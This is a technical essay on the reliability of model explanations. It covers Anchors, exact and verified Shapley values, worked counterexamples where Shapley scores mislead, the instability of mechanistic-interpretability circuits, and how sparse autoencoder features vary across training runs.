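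The counterexamples help a little, because they show a specific change that reverses the decision. But they come from a search for any such change, not the smallest one, so they can't measure importance either. Some researchers use a version of the Shapley value to derive importance scores from the sufficient sets. Someone who only wants to know whether certain facts were enough for a decision doesn't need scores.

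### Anchors

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2018, produces the rules with exceptions described earlier. It uses sampling to estimate how often a rule holds, so it runs on any model and takes much less time than a proof. Bassan and colleagues report that Anchors takes about half a second to explain a digit, compared with 122 seconds for their own method.

They also tested 100 of its explanations per dataset against the strict definition, and found that 25 were sufficient for digits, 17 for traffic signs and 3 for colour photographs. The free pixels could change by only 1% of the brightness range for digits and traffic signs, and 0.1% for photographs, so a person could hardly tell the exceptions from the original images.

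The strict definition is a harsh test for Anchors, which does not guarantee rules without exceptions. Suppose a network changes its decision only when 20 features the rule leaves free are all below 0.1. If each feature varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a random sample lands in this region with probability 10^−20. Anchors would almost certainly miss it and report a perfect rule. The rule would fail the strict definition but still be right for almost every input drawn this way.

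Wu and colleagues used a test closer to what Anchors is meant to do. They kept the pixels in the explanation and replaced the rest with pixels from other images in the same dataset. The table shows for how many of 100 explanations the decision never changed.

| Images tried as background | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 15 |

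The low survival rate in the last row is compatible with very reliable rules, since a rule with one exception in 1,000 backgrounds has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 random ones. The first row is more worrying, because rules that reliable would survive ten backgrounds 99% of the time, yet 15 of the digit explanations and 28 of the traffic sign explanations had already failed. Some of the rules must therefore have far more exceptions than one in 1,000.

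Wu and colleagues compare these figures with a robustness of 100% for VeriX, but VeriX guarantees only that the decision stays the same when the remaining pixels change by up to 5% for a digit or 0.5% for a traffic sign. The test of Anchors replaced those pixels entirely, and VeriX's explanations might well fail some replacements that large too.

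## Can Shapley values be computed exactly, and do the exact values mislead?

A sufficient set is proven to guarantee the network's output, but it doesn't score individual features. Shapley values do, but for most networks people only estimate them by sampling. The techniques that verifiers use to prove sufficiency can also prove upper and lower bounds on a Shapley value, and for some small networks they can compute it exactly. Even the exact value can be 0 for the one feature that guarantees the output.

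### Why exact values are expensive

A feature's Shapley value averages its marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features, so each additional feature doubles the number of model evaluations. Averaging over 100 background rows multiplies that number by 100. An exact calculation then takes about 105 million evaluations for a table with 20 columns and about 10^20 for a table with 60.

There is good reason to doubt that any method, even one that avoids listing the subsets, can compute exact Shapley values quickly for all networks. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, note that the computation is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"). The better-known class NP contains problems of deciding whether a solution exists, such as whether any input makes a network output 1. #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many inputs make the network output 1.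 A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would also solve every problem in #P quickly, and researchers generally regard #P-hard problems as much harder than those in NP.

Shapley values can be used to count the inputs for which a network outputs 1, as the small network g shows. When absent features are averaged over all eight binary inputs, the scores at (1, 1, 1) are 1/8, 1/8 and 0. They must add up to the output at that point, which is 1, minus the average output. The average is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, so g outputs 1 for 3/4 × 8 = 6 inputs. The same calculation works for any network that outputs 0 or 1. ReLUs can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can check whether its inputs satisfy any given logical formula. A fast way to compute Shapley values for every network would therefore give a fast way to count the solutions of every formula, and nobody knows one.

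This argument fails with a single baseline, because the scores then add up to the difference between two outputs that are easy to compute. But Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that computing exact values is intractable for several kinds of neural network even in this simplest version. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a method that is fast on many of the networks people use.

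### Models that escape

For a linear model, the Shapley value of feature i is its weight times the difference between its present value and its average value, wi(xi − mean of xi). For an additive model with a separate curve for each feature, the Shapley value is the height of the feature's curve at its present value minus the curve's average height.

Decision trees also have a shortcut. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, only one of which is active for any input, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. A program can therefore deal with one leaf at a time. Take a single baseline, and suppose that a leaf becomes active exactly when a certain features have their present values and b others still have their baseline values. As features arrive in a random order, the last of the a features switches the leaf on, provided that none of the b features has arrived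 yet. Each of the a features gets

(a − 1)! × b! / (a + b)!

times the leaf's value. A similar formula gives the negative credit of the b features, which switch the leaf off. The work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of subsets, and for several background rows the program averages the results.

The shortcut also works for an ensemble that sums its trees' outputs, but not for one that takes a majority vote, because a vote is not a sum. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing exact values is tractable for regression tree ensembles and intractable for classification tree ensembles.

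Some much more expressive models escape too. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study models that represent an enormous table of outputs as a combination of small tables. In the simplest kind, a tensor train, the output is a product of matrices:

f(x) = A1[x1] × A2[x2] × … × An[xn]

Each feature's value selects one matrix from a short list. If absent features vary independently, averaging over an absent feature replaces its matrix with an average matrix. The weight of a subset in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so a program can go through the chain of matrices once, keeping a running total for each possible number of present features. It therefore never has to separate the exponentially many subsets by anything other than size. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz also prove that with enough parallel processors, the running time grows only as a power of log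 n.

An analysis using tensor trains covers binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. It shows that exact Shapley values are tractable if the network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, is bounded, but remain hard to compute if only the depth is fixed. A rough argument shows why width matters more. Each neuron in the first layer adds up n terms of −1 or +1, so its sum has at most n + 1 possible values. With three neurons and 100 features, a program that reads the features one by one has to distinguish at most about a million combinations of partial sums, compared with 2^100 subsets of features. Later layers receive only the three resulting activations, so adding more layers creates no new combinations. Ordinary networks are not binarized and are usually much wider, so this result does not make their exact Shapley values tractable.

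### Bounding many subsets at once

Verified SHAP works on ordinary networks. It exploits the fact that a feature's marginal contribution is often the same, or nearly the same, for a large number of subsets. To find the Shapley value of feature i, the algorithm does the following:

1. Put all subsets of the other features into one group, called a branch.
2. Use bound propagation to find a lower and an upper bound on i's marginal contribution that hold for every subset in the branch.
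3. Multiply both bounds by the branch's weight, and add up the results over all branches. The Shapley value must lie between the two totals.
4. Choose a branch and another feature j, and split the branch into the subsets that contain j and those that don't.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the totals meet or are close enough.

The weight of a branch has a simple formula. If s features have been used for splitting, and the branch includes r of them and excludes the rest, its weight is

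r! × (s − r)! / (s + 1)!

This is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, the r included features come before i and the s − r excluded ones come after it. The formula doesn't involve the features not yet used for splitting, so the algorithm can compute the weight of a branch with billions of subsets without listing them.

For x1 in g, with a baseline of zero, the first branch contains four subsets: none, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}. g is always 1 when x1 is present and can be anything from 0 to 1 when x1 is absent, so x1 contributes between 0 and 1. The branch has a weight of 1, so the bounds on the Shapley value are also [0, 1].

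Splitting on x2 produces two branches with a weight of 1/2 each:

| Branch | Output without x1 | Output with x1 | Contribution of x1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 absent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x2 present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both totals are now 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, so the Shapley value is exactly 1/2. The algorithm never had to split on x3. Splitting on x3 first would have been useless, because both new branches would still have had bounds of [0, 1]. Boetius and colleagues therefore use bounds on the gradient to choose a feature that could strongly affect the contribution. They first split the branches in which the weight times the gap between the bounds is largest.

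Bound propagation works on continuous ranges, but a feature is either present or absent. The algorithm therefore also allows features to be partly present, as a mixture of their present and baseline values. The bounds remain valid because the mixtures include the two real cases. On three small datasets, the mixtures made the bounds only slightly looser.

If the splitting continues long enough, every branch contains a single subset and the result is exact, but getting there takes as much work as evaluating the formula directly. The algorithm saves time when the bounds meet earlier. With the type of bound propagation that Boetius and colleagues use, the bounds for a linear model meet before the first split. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its bounds also meet once each branch lies within one piece.

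### How far does this scale?

Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with the standard program for listing every subset. They explained ten decisions for each dataset, using 100 background rows and a 600-second time limit. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means each Shapley value is known to plus or minus 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Listing every subset | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
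|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

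Exact values were feasible for up to 25 features. This is an advance, but the comparison with the standard program somewhat overstates it, because that program failed above 20 features from lack of memory, not time. The automobile network has two layers of 32 neurons, and listing all subsets of its features takes about 3.4 billion evaluations. A modern graphics processor could probably do these in minutes if the program ran them in batches, but batching would not make 60 features feasible.

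The result for 60 features is also weaker than it looks. If all the features contributed equally to the output, each would get 1.7% of it, so a margin of 10% might not show whether a score is positive. In a separate run on one sonar input, the margin was still 1.13% after 400 seconds. The method also failed to reach a 10% margin on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. Users can at least anticipate this, because wide initial bounds strongly predicted a long computation.

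The time needed to compute exact Shapley values depends on the network as well as the number of features. On the mushroom data, the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, even for a network with 32,768 hidden neurons. Boetius and colleagues think these networks probably all learned similar decision boundaries, since nearly all of them classified the mushrooms perfectly. The type of neuron made more difference. Exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU but 670 seconds with tanh, which is a smooth curve. Bounds within 1% took only 37 seconds with tanh, so most of the extra time was spent narrowing those bounds to the exact values.

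The most striking result is for an image of a handwritten 2, which Boetius and colleagues divided into an 8 × 8 grid to find how much each square contributed to the network's score for "4". The 64 squares have more than 10^19 subsets, but the algorithm found the exact values in 34 seconds. The researchers attribute this speed to the network's output being constant across many subsets. Using zero as the baseline probably helped. Zero normally means black in these images, and replacing a black square with black changes nothing, so probably well under 64 squares could affect the score.

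### Checking the estimators

Exact values also let researchers measure the error of sampling methods on networks that were previously too large for such a test. Boetius and colleagues found that Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as it had been in tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR, a newer estimator that combines sampling with a fitted tree model, did well on some networks and badly on others. Earlier tests on tree models had not revealed this inconsistency, so testing an estimator only on models whose exact values are easy to compute can miss its weaknesses.

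Kernel SHAP and TreeMSR both ran out of memory before they could match the precision of Verified SHAP. Boetius and colleagues add that a single estimate doesn't show how far off it might be, and that repeating Kernel SHAP 100 times to find out took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while computing the exact answer took 25. But ten repetitions would usually be enough to estimate the variation roughly. On the automobile data, ten would have taken about 35 seconds, compared with 316 for the exact values.

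The exact values are also exact only for the background rows supplied. In the credit experiments of Hwang and colleagues, runs disagreed mostly because they used different background rows, so Verified SHAP would have reproduced the disagreement.

### An exact zero for the feature that decides

Consider another small network with two binary inputs:

f(x1, x2) = −1/2 + (3/2)x1 + 2 ReLU(x2 − x1)

| x1 | x2 | f |
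|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, explain the output of 1 at (1, 1) for a regression tree with the same four outputs. Once x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, so {x1} is the only minimal sufficient set. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient set, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

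Now let absent features take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The average output is 3/4 when neither feature is present, 1 when only x1 is present, 5/4 when only x2 is present, and 1 when both are. There are two orders in which the features can arrive:

| Order | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x2 first | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
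| Shapley value | 0 | 1/4 |

Changing x1 raises the output to 3/2, while changing x2 has no effect. Yet the exact Shapley value of x1 is 0, and x2 receives all of the attribution. Anyone who reads these scores as importance for this output would wrongly conclude that only x2 mattered.

A result in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) helps explain this. Adding a feature to a sufficient set changes nothing, so all the credit comes from subsets that are not sufficient. In f, x2 gets credit only when x1 is absent. If a is the output at (0, 0) and b is the output at (0, 1), the same sum gives x2 a score of (b − a)/8. This score depends entirely on how f behaves when x1 is 0, even though x1 is 1 in the input we are explaining.

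x1 scores exactly 0 only because its two credits happen to cancel. If f(0, 1) were 1.4 instead of 1.5, x1 would get about 0.04 and x2 about 0.24, so x2 would still rank far above x1. This reversal doesn't depend on binary inputs either. If both features can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, fixing x1 at 1 still guarantees an output of 1, yet the exact Shapley values are 1/12 for x1 and 1/3 for x2.

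Létoffé and colleagues also describe a function with a limited slope and two continuous inputs. The score of x2 is α, a constant in the function's formula, and the score of x1 is 0, even though x1 alone is again sufficient. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the definition of sufficiency to such numerical outputs by requiring the output to remain similar instead of identical.

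It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common such functions are. Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. This goes further than their examples support, because the examples don't show how many trained models have similarly misleading scores. Researchers could reasonably start with a few conclusions that affect people, and check each one by changing the top-ranked features and running the model again.

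### Scores based on sufficiency

The Shapley formula accepts any value function, so one can keep the formula and replace the average output with something else. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, proposed a corrected version for this purpose. In its current form, the value function is:

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise

For f at (1, 1), v is 1 whenever S contains x1. Adding x1 raises v from 0 to 1 in both orders, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In general, a feature gets a score of 0 if and only if it appears in no minimal sufficient set. For g at (1, 1, 1), where either x1 or x2 is enough, the corrected scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as the ordinary Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

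The correction also makes a classifier's scores independent of the numbers used to code its classes. If a program codes three classes as 0, 1 and 7 and averages the codes, recoding the last class as 4 can change the Shapley values without changing any decision. The corrected scores don't change, because they depend only on whether the decision stays the same.

However, the corrected scores can miss differences in the features' weights because they ignore the size of the output. For the model that approves an applicant when x1 + x2/10 is at least 1.05, the only minimal sufficient set was {x1, x2}, so both features get a corrected score of 1/2, although x1 has ten times the weight of x2. The ordinary Shapley values of the sum x1 + x2/10 would show this difference.

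The corrected scores can also give credit that some people would consider a mistake. Amoukou and Brunel objected to crediting x3 at (1, 1, 1) in the model that outputs x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. But x2 and x3 together guarantee an output of 1 whatever x1 is. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, and the corrected scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, which give x3 as much credit as x1. So even people who agree that a score should reflect what matters to the present decision can disagree about which features matter.

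Computing the corrected scores is also difficult, because each subset requires a proof of sufficiency rather than an average. Létoffé and colleagues reported in 2025 that the scores are tractable for some families of classifiers, but their 2026 overview describes exact computation as an open problem. Their program, nuSHAP, samples random orders, which reintroduces estimation error. For complex models, it also replaces the proof with a check on a finite sample, counting a set as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it. Like Anchors, this check can miss rare exceptions, and a set that matches no other sampled input passes automatically.

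Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the first few features. The average overlap was about 0.84 on the iris data but 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated. This is too strong for the iris data, although any two rankings of its four features must overlap a good deal. The low figures show that the choice of value function matters in practice, but they can't settle which tool is right, since the tools estimate different quantities.

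### What did Shapley values promise?

One defense of the ordinary Shapley values is that they were meant to divide the difference between the output and its average, not to identify sufficient sets. At (1, 1), f outputs 1, which is 1/4 above the average of 3/4, and the scores 0 and 1/4 add up to that difference. Learning only that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, so x2 does carry information about the output.

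The critics respond to this defence in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They say they can't see any meaning the scores could have that wouldn't mislead people who rely on them. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who helped introduce Shapley values for explaining models and wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0.

The quotation is ambiguous. The mathematical property behind it concerns a feature that makes no difference whichever other features are present. In f, x2 makes a difference when x1 is absent, so its score of 1/4 doesn't violate the property. The score of 0 for x1 doesn't violate it either, because the property doesn't say that a score of 0 means no influence. But a loan applicant who reads that a feature has "no influence on the prediction" will take this to mean the prediction about her, and on that reading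 the claim is false for x1.

The defence therefore shows that the counterexample doesn't undermine the theorem or reveal an error in the Shapley value. But the defence doesn't justify the way many people use the scores. A lender could correctly report that x2 accounts for the whole difference from the average, but could not then correctly tell the applicant that x2 was the reason for her result.

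Part of the trouble comes from averaging over baselines that give opposite answers. Compared with (0, 0), the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 1/2 for x1 and 1 for x2. Compared with (0, 1), they are −1/2 and 0. The other two baselines, (1, 0) and (1, 1), already have an output of 1 and give both features 0. The average over the four is 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2, as before. This average hides what the separate results show, which is that x1 matters and that the direction of its effect depends on the baseline.

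### Two ways of averaging

Critics of SHAP also disagree about how to average over absent features when features are correlated. Boetius and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2020) among these critics and say they don't aim to defend SHAP's foundations. Sundararajan and Najmi compared several ways of averaging.

Conditional SHAP averages the model's output over inputs that share the values of the present features, as Lundberg and Lee originally proposed. Interventional SHAP fills in the absent features from background rows, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Marzouk and colleagues note that Kernel SHAP and the usual program for trees typically compute the interventional version.

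Suppose that x1 always equals x2 in the data, and that (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. For f at (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives x1 and x2 the same score, 3/8, even though f uses the two features quite differently. Interventional SHAP gives x1 a score of 1/4 and x2 a score of 1/2. These scores reflect the difference, but they depend on f's output of 3/2 at (0, 1), an input that never occurs in the data.

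Conditional SHAP can fail more badly with a finite dataset. Suppose that every person in a table has a unique value in each of ten columns, and that we estimate the conditional averages from the table itself. Any single value identifies the person, so the first feature added determines the model's output and gets all the credit. Every feature comes first equally often, so each gets a tenth of the difference between the person's output and the average output, even if the model ignores nine of the columns. In practice, people have to smooth the data or model its distribution, which adds another choice.

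The conditional version is also harder to compute. The shortcut for decision trees works because interventional SHAP can treat each background row as a separate baseline and average the results. A conditional average uses different rows for different subsets, so the shortcut no longer applies. Marzouk and colleagues prove that when the distribution comes from a finite dataset, interventional values for a decision tree can be computed in polynomial time, but conditional values are NP-hard to compute. People may choose the interventional version because an exact program exists for it rather than because it answers their question.

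The counterexample holds however this dispute is settled. The features are independent in the original calculation for f, so both versions give the same scores, and x1 still gets 0.

The following scores for f at (1, 1) are all exact:

| Value function | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Baseline (0, 1) | −1/2 | 0 |
| Average over all four binary inputs | 0 | 1/4 |
| Interventional average, in data where x1 always equals x2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
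| Conditional average, in the same data | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 if the set is sufficient, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

An exact method removes estimation error, but that error would have been small here. With the average over all four inputs, sampling 100 random orders would estimate x1's score with a typical error of 0.025. The same score ranges from −1/2 to 1 depending on the value function, and a more precise calculation doesn't help the user choose that function.

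## Are explanations of a network's internal parts more reliable?

The exact scores for f disagree because each one measures something different about the same outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs internally, researchers look for the parts responsible for those outputs. But they still have to choose what should replace a part they remove, and several different explanations can fit the network equally well.

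### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. For example, a language model that reads "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" should continue with a number above 32. Researchers usually search for the circuit behind such a behaviour as follows:

1. Run the network on an input and on an altered version of it, such as the same sentence with a different year.
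2. Run it on the original input again, but give one connection the value it had on the altered input. This is called patching.
3. Measure how much the output changes.
4. Do the same for every connection, and average the effects over many inputs.
5. Keep the strongest connections.

The altered input serves as a baseline. In the small network g, we can patch the connection from x1 to the ReLU, using (0, 0, 0) as the altered input. At (1, 1, 1), the ReLU then receives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and the output stays at 1. At (1, 0, 1), it receives 1 instead of 0, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

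Patching every connection separately takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections at the level researchers usually study, so exact effects require about 65,000 runs for each input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates these effects much faster by multiplying the change in a connection's value by the gradient. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. The table shows how far the output of g falls when we patch the connection from x1, according to each method.

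| x1, x2 | Exact | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

EAP misses the connection entirely because of saturation. The input (1, 0, 1) lies exactly on the bend of g, where standard software takes the gradient to be 0. The exact effects contain no error, but they vary across the four inputs because x1 matters only when x2 is absent. Their standard deviation is 0.43, which is 1.7 times their average of 1/4, and the effect does not equal that average at any of the inputs.

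### Where the variation comes from

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such effects vary in real language models. For two tasks in GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of every connection on every input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

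They describe the increase as noise added by the approximation, which is slightly misleading. EAP's scores generally varied less than the exact effects in absolute terms, but their averages shrank even more, which saturation could explain. Either way, it is harder to tell from EAP's scores which connections matter.

Variation in the exact effects reflects real differences between inputs, so computing the effects more precisely can't remove it. A larger dataset can't remove it either, but does make the average more reliable. With 100 inputs, the typical error in the average is about 5% if the standard deviation is half the average, and 10% if the two are equal.

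A small error in a connection's average effect can change the circuit, because researchers include the connection only if the average is above a cutoff. Errors of this size would be tolerable if researchers only reported the averages. Suppose a connection's true average effect is 5% above the cutoff. When the average is estimated from 100 inputs, the connection drops out of the circuit about 17% of the time if the typical error is 5%, and about 32% of the time if it is 10%. A network with thousands of connections can have many this close to the cutoff.

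### How much do circuits change?

To see how these errors affect whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, one of them trained to follow instructions. They studied three tasks:

- **Greater-Than:** completing a date, as above.
- **Indirect object:** completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".
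- **Agreement:** choosing a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

For each task, the researchers made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which picks examples at random from the original dataset and allows repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

The overlap between two circuits is their Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. The error in the last column is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

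| Task | Model | Overlap, resampled data | Overlap, new data | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
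| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |

When the data is resampled, the average overlap between circuits is 0.561, which means that two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their connections. The lowest figure, 0.33, means they share about half. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight combinations meets this standard.

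The error column shows that in four of the six Llama rows, the circuit disagrees with the model on about two thirds of the inputs or more. These circuits don't explain the model's behaviour, so their instability is weak evidence about whether better circuits would be stable. The agreement circuits in Llama are among the more stable ones but have the highest errors, so stability is again not evidence of faithfulness. The Greater-Than circuits are the most worrying, because they reproduce the model's answer about 79% of the time and still change a lot.

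New data give more stable circuits than resampled data and, for the indirect-object task in Llama, reduce the error from 0.66 to 0.15. This is also odd, because a new dataset should contain just as much sampling noise as a resampled one of the same size. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, but the two experiments probably differ in some other way, such as the size of the datasets.

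The choice of settings can change the circuit even more than the data can. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations for Llama Instruct on Greater-Than. One produced a circuit of 28 connections with an error of 0.19. Another, which took the median over inputs instead of the sum and patched in different values, produced a circuit of 10 connections with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet reproduced the model about equally well. This resembles a Rashomon set, except that it contains equally good explanations of one model rather than equally good models.

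On the indirect-object task, one overlap was only 0.071, but this isn't very informative because these circuits were tiny and inaccurate, with three to twelve connections each and errors of at least 0.69.

Some connections recur across circuits found with different settings. In 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, 464 connections appeared at least once. Four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to the paper's list of frequencies, although its text gives the number as seven. Researchers could report these frequencies instead of a single circuit, to separate the connections that recur from those that depend on the settings.

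These experiments cover small models, simple grammatical or numerical tasks and one family of approximations. Other methods also have to average over inputs and choose a cutoff, so they face similar problems, though the amount of variation may differ. Méloux and colleagues point out that more data or better approximations could remove some of this variation, so instability alone doesn't prove that several circuits are correct.

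### Sparse autoencoders

A circuit is hard to understand if each of its components does several unrelated things, as single neurons often do. Researchers therefore look for more meaningful units with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's hidden values h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + z1d1 + z2d2 + … + zFdF

The directions d1 to dF and the constant b are the same for every input, while the activations z1 to zF depend on the input and are mostly 0. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping only a few activations above 0. Researchers call the directions features, although they are not input features, and label each one by looking at the texts on which it is active, such as texts with percentage signs or adverbs like "often".

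The list usually contains more directions than h has values, so the solution isn't unique. *PhysSAE* (2026) notes that infinitely many lists can reconstruct the hidden values equally well with the same sparsity. The random starting weights influence which of these lists training returns.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the influence of the random seed by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

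When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, they shared only 30% of their features. The figure was 42% for autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger autoencoders overlapped less.

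Small lists of features can be far more stable. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026) trained an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched. But 15 broad categories of sentences are a much coarser description than 131,000 features of individual tokens, and the broader description is easier to reproduce. Similarly, the delivery networks matched more often on kinds of information than on individual stops.

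### Are features that don't recur false?

Paulo and Belrose found that many features that appear in only one run were easy to interpret, which suggests they are not just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label accurately predicted when it would be active. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words.

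Two different descriptions of the same thing can both be correct. Suppose a town is 3 km east and 4 km north of us. If we turn the axes so that one points straight at the town, its position becomes 5 km along that axis and 0 km along the other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) attributes the seed problem to this kind of ambiguity: if a model represents a concept as a curved surface, several sets of directions can cover the surface equally well.

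In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the share of unstable features fell but levelled off at about 8%.

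The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered roughly the same region of the hidden space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known directions. The autoencoders recovered the 80 unrelated directions almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the features learned for them reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

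Unstable features also had less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructed hidden values and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next word. Removing unstable features made little difference, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for these features being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation rather than meaning.

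So a feature that doesn't recur can be part of a valid description without being a unit that the model uses. This matters when someone wants to switch a feature off, because two autoencoders can reconstruct the hidden values equally well and still predict different effects of removing a feature. On the map, setting the northward distance to 0 puts us 3 km east of where we started, but setting the distance along the turned axis to 0 puts us back at the start. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises from such an ambiguity, and some may be spurious.

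A convincing label can't settle whether the model uses a feature. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any stable features, but automatic labelling could still give high scores. Recurrence across autoencoders is better evidence, although it isn't proof. All 96 autoencoders saw the same data in the same order, so a feature could recur because of that dataset or the training method.

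### Circuits with proved guarantees

Verifiers, the programs used to prove that a set of input features is sufficient, can also prove that a circuit matches its network over a whole region of inputs. The small network g shows why this is a stronger test than checking sample inputs. If we replace the connection from x1 with 0, the remaining circuit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x2). It agrees with g at (1, 1, 1), but at (1, 0.9, 1) it outputs 0.9 and g outputs 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the circuit would pass at the first input and fail at the second.

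Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two guarantees. An input-robust circuit satisfies

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

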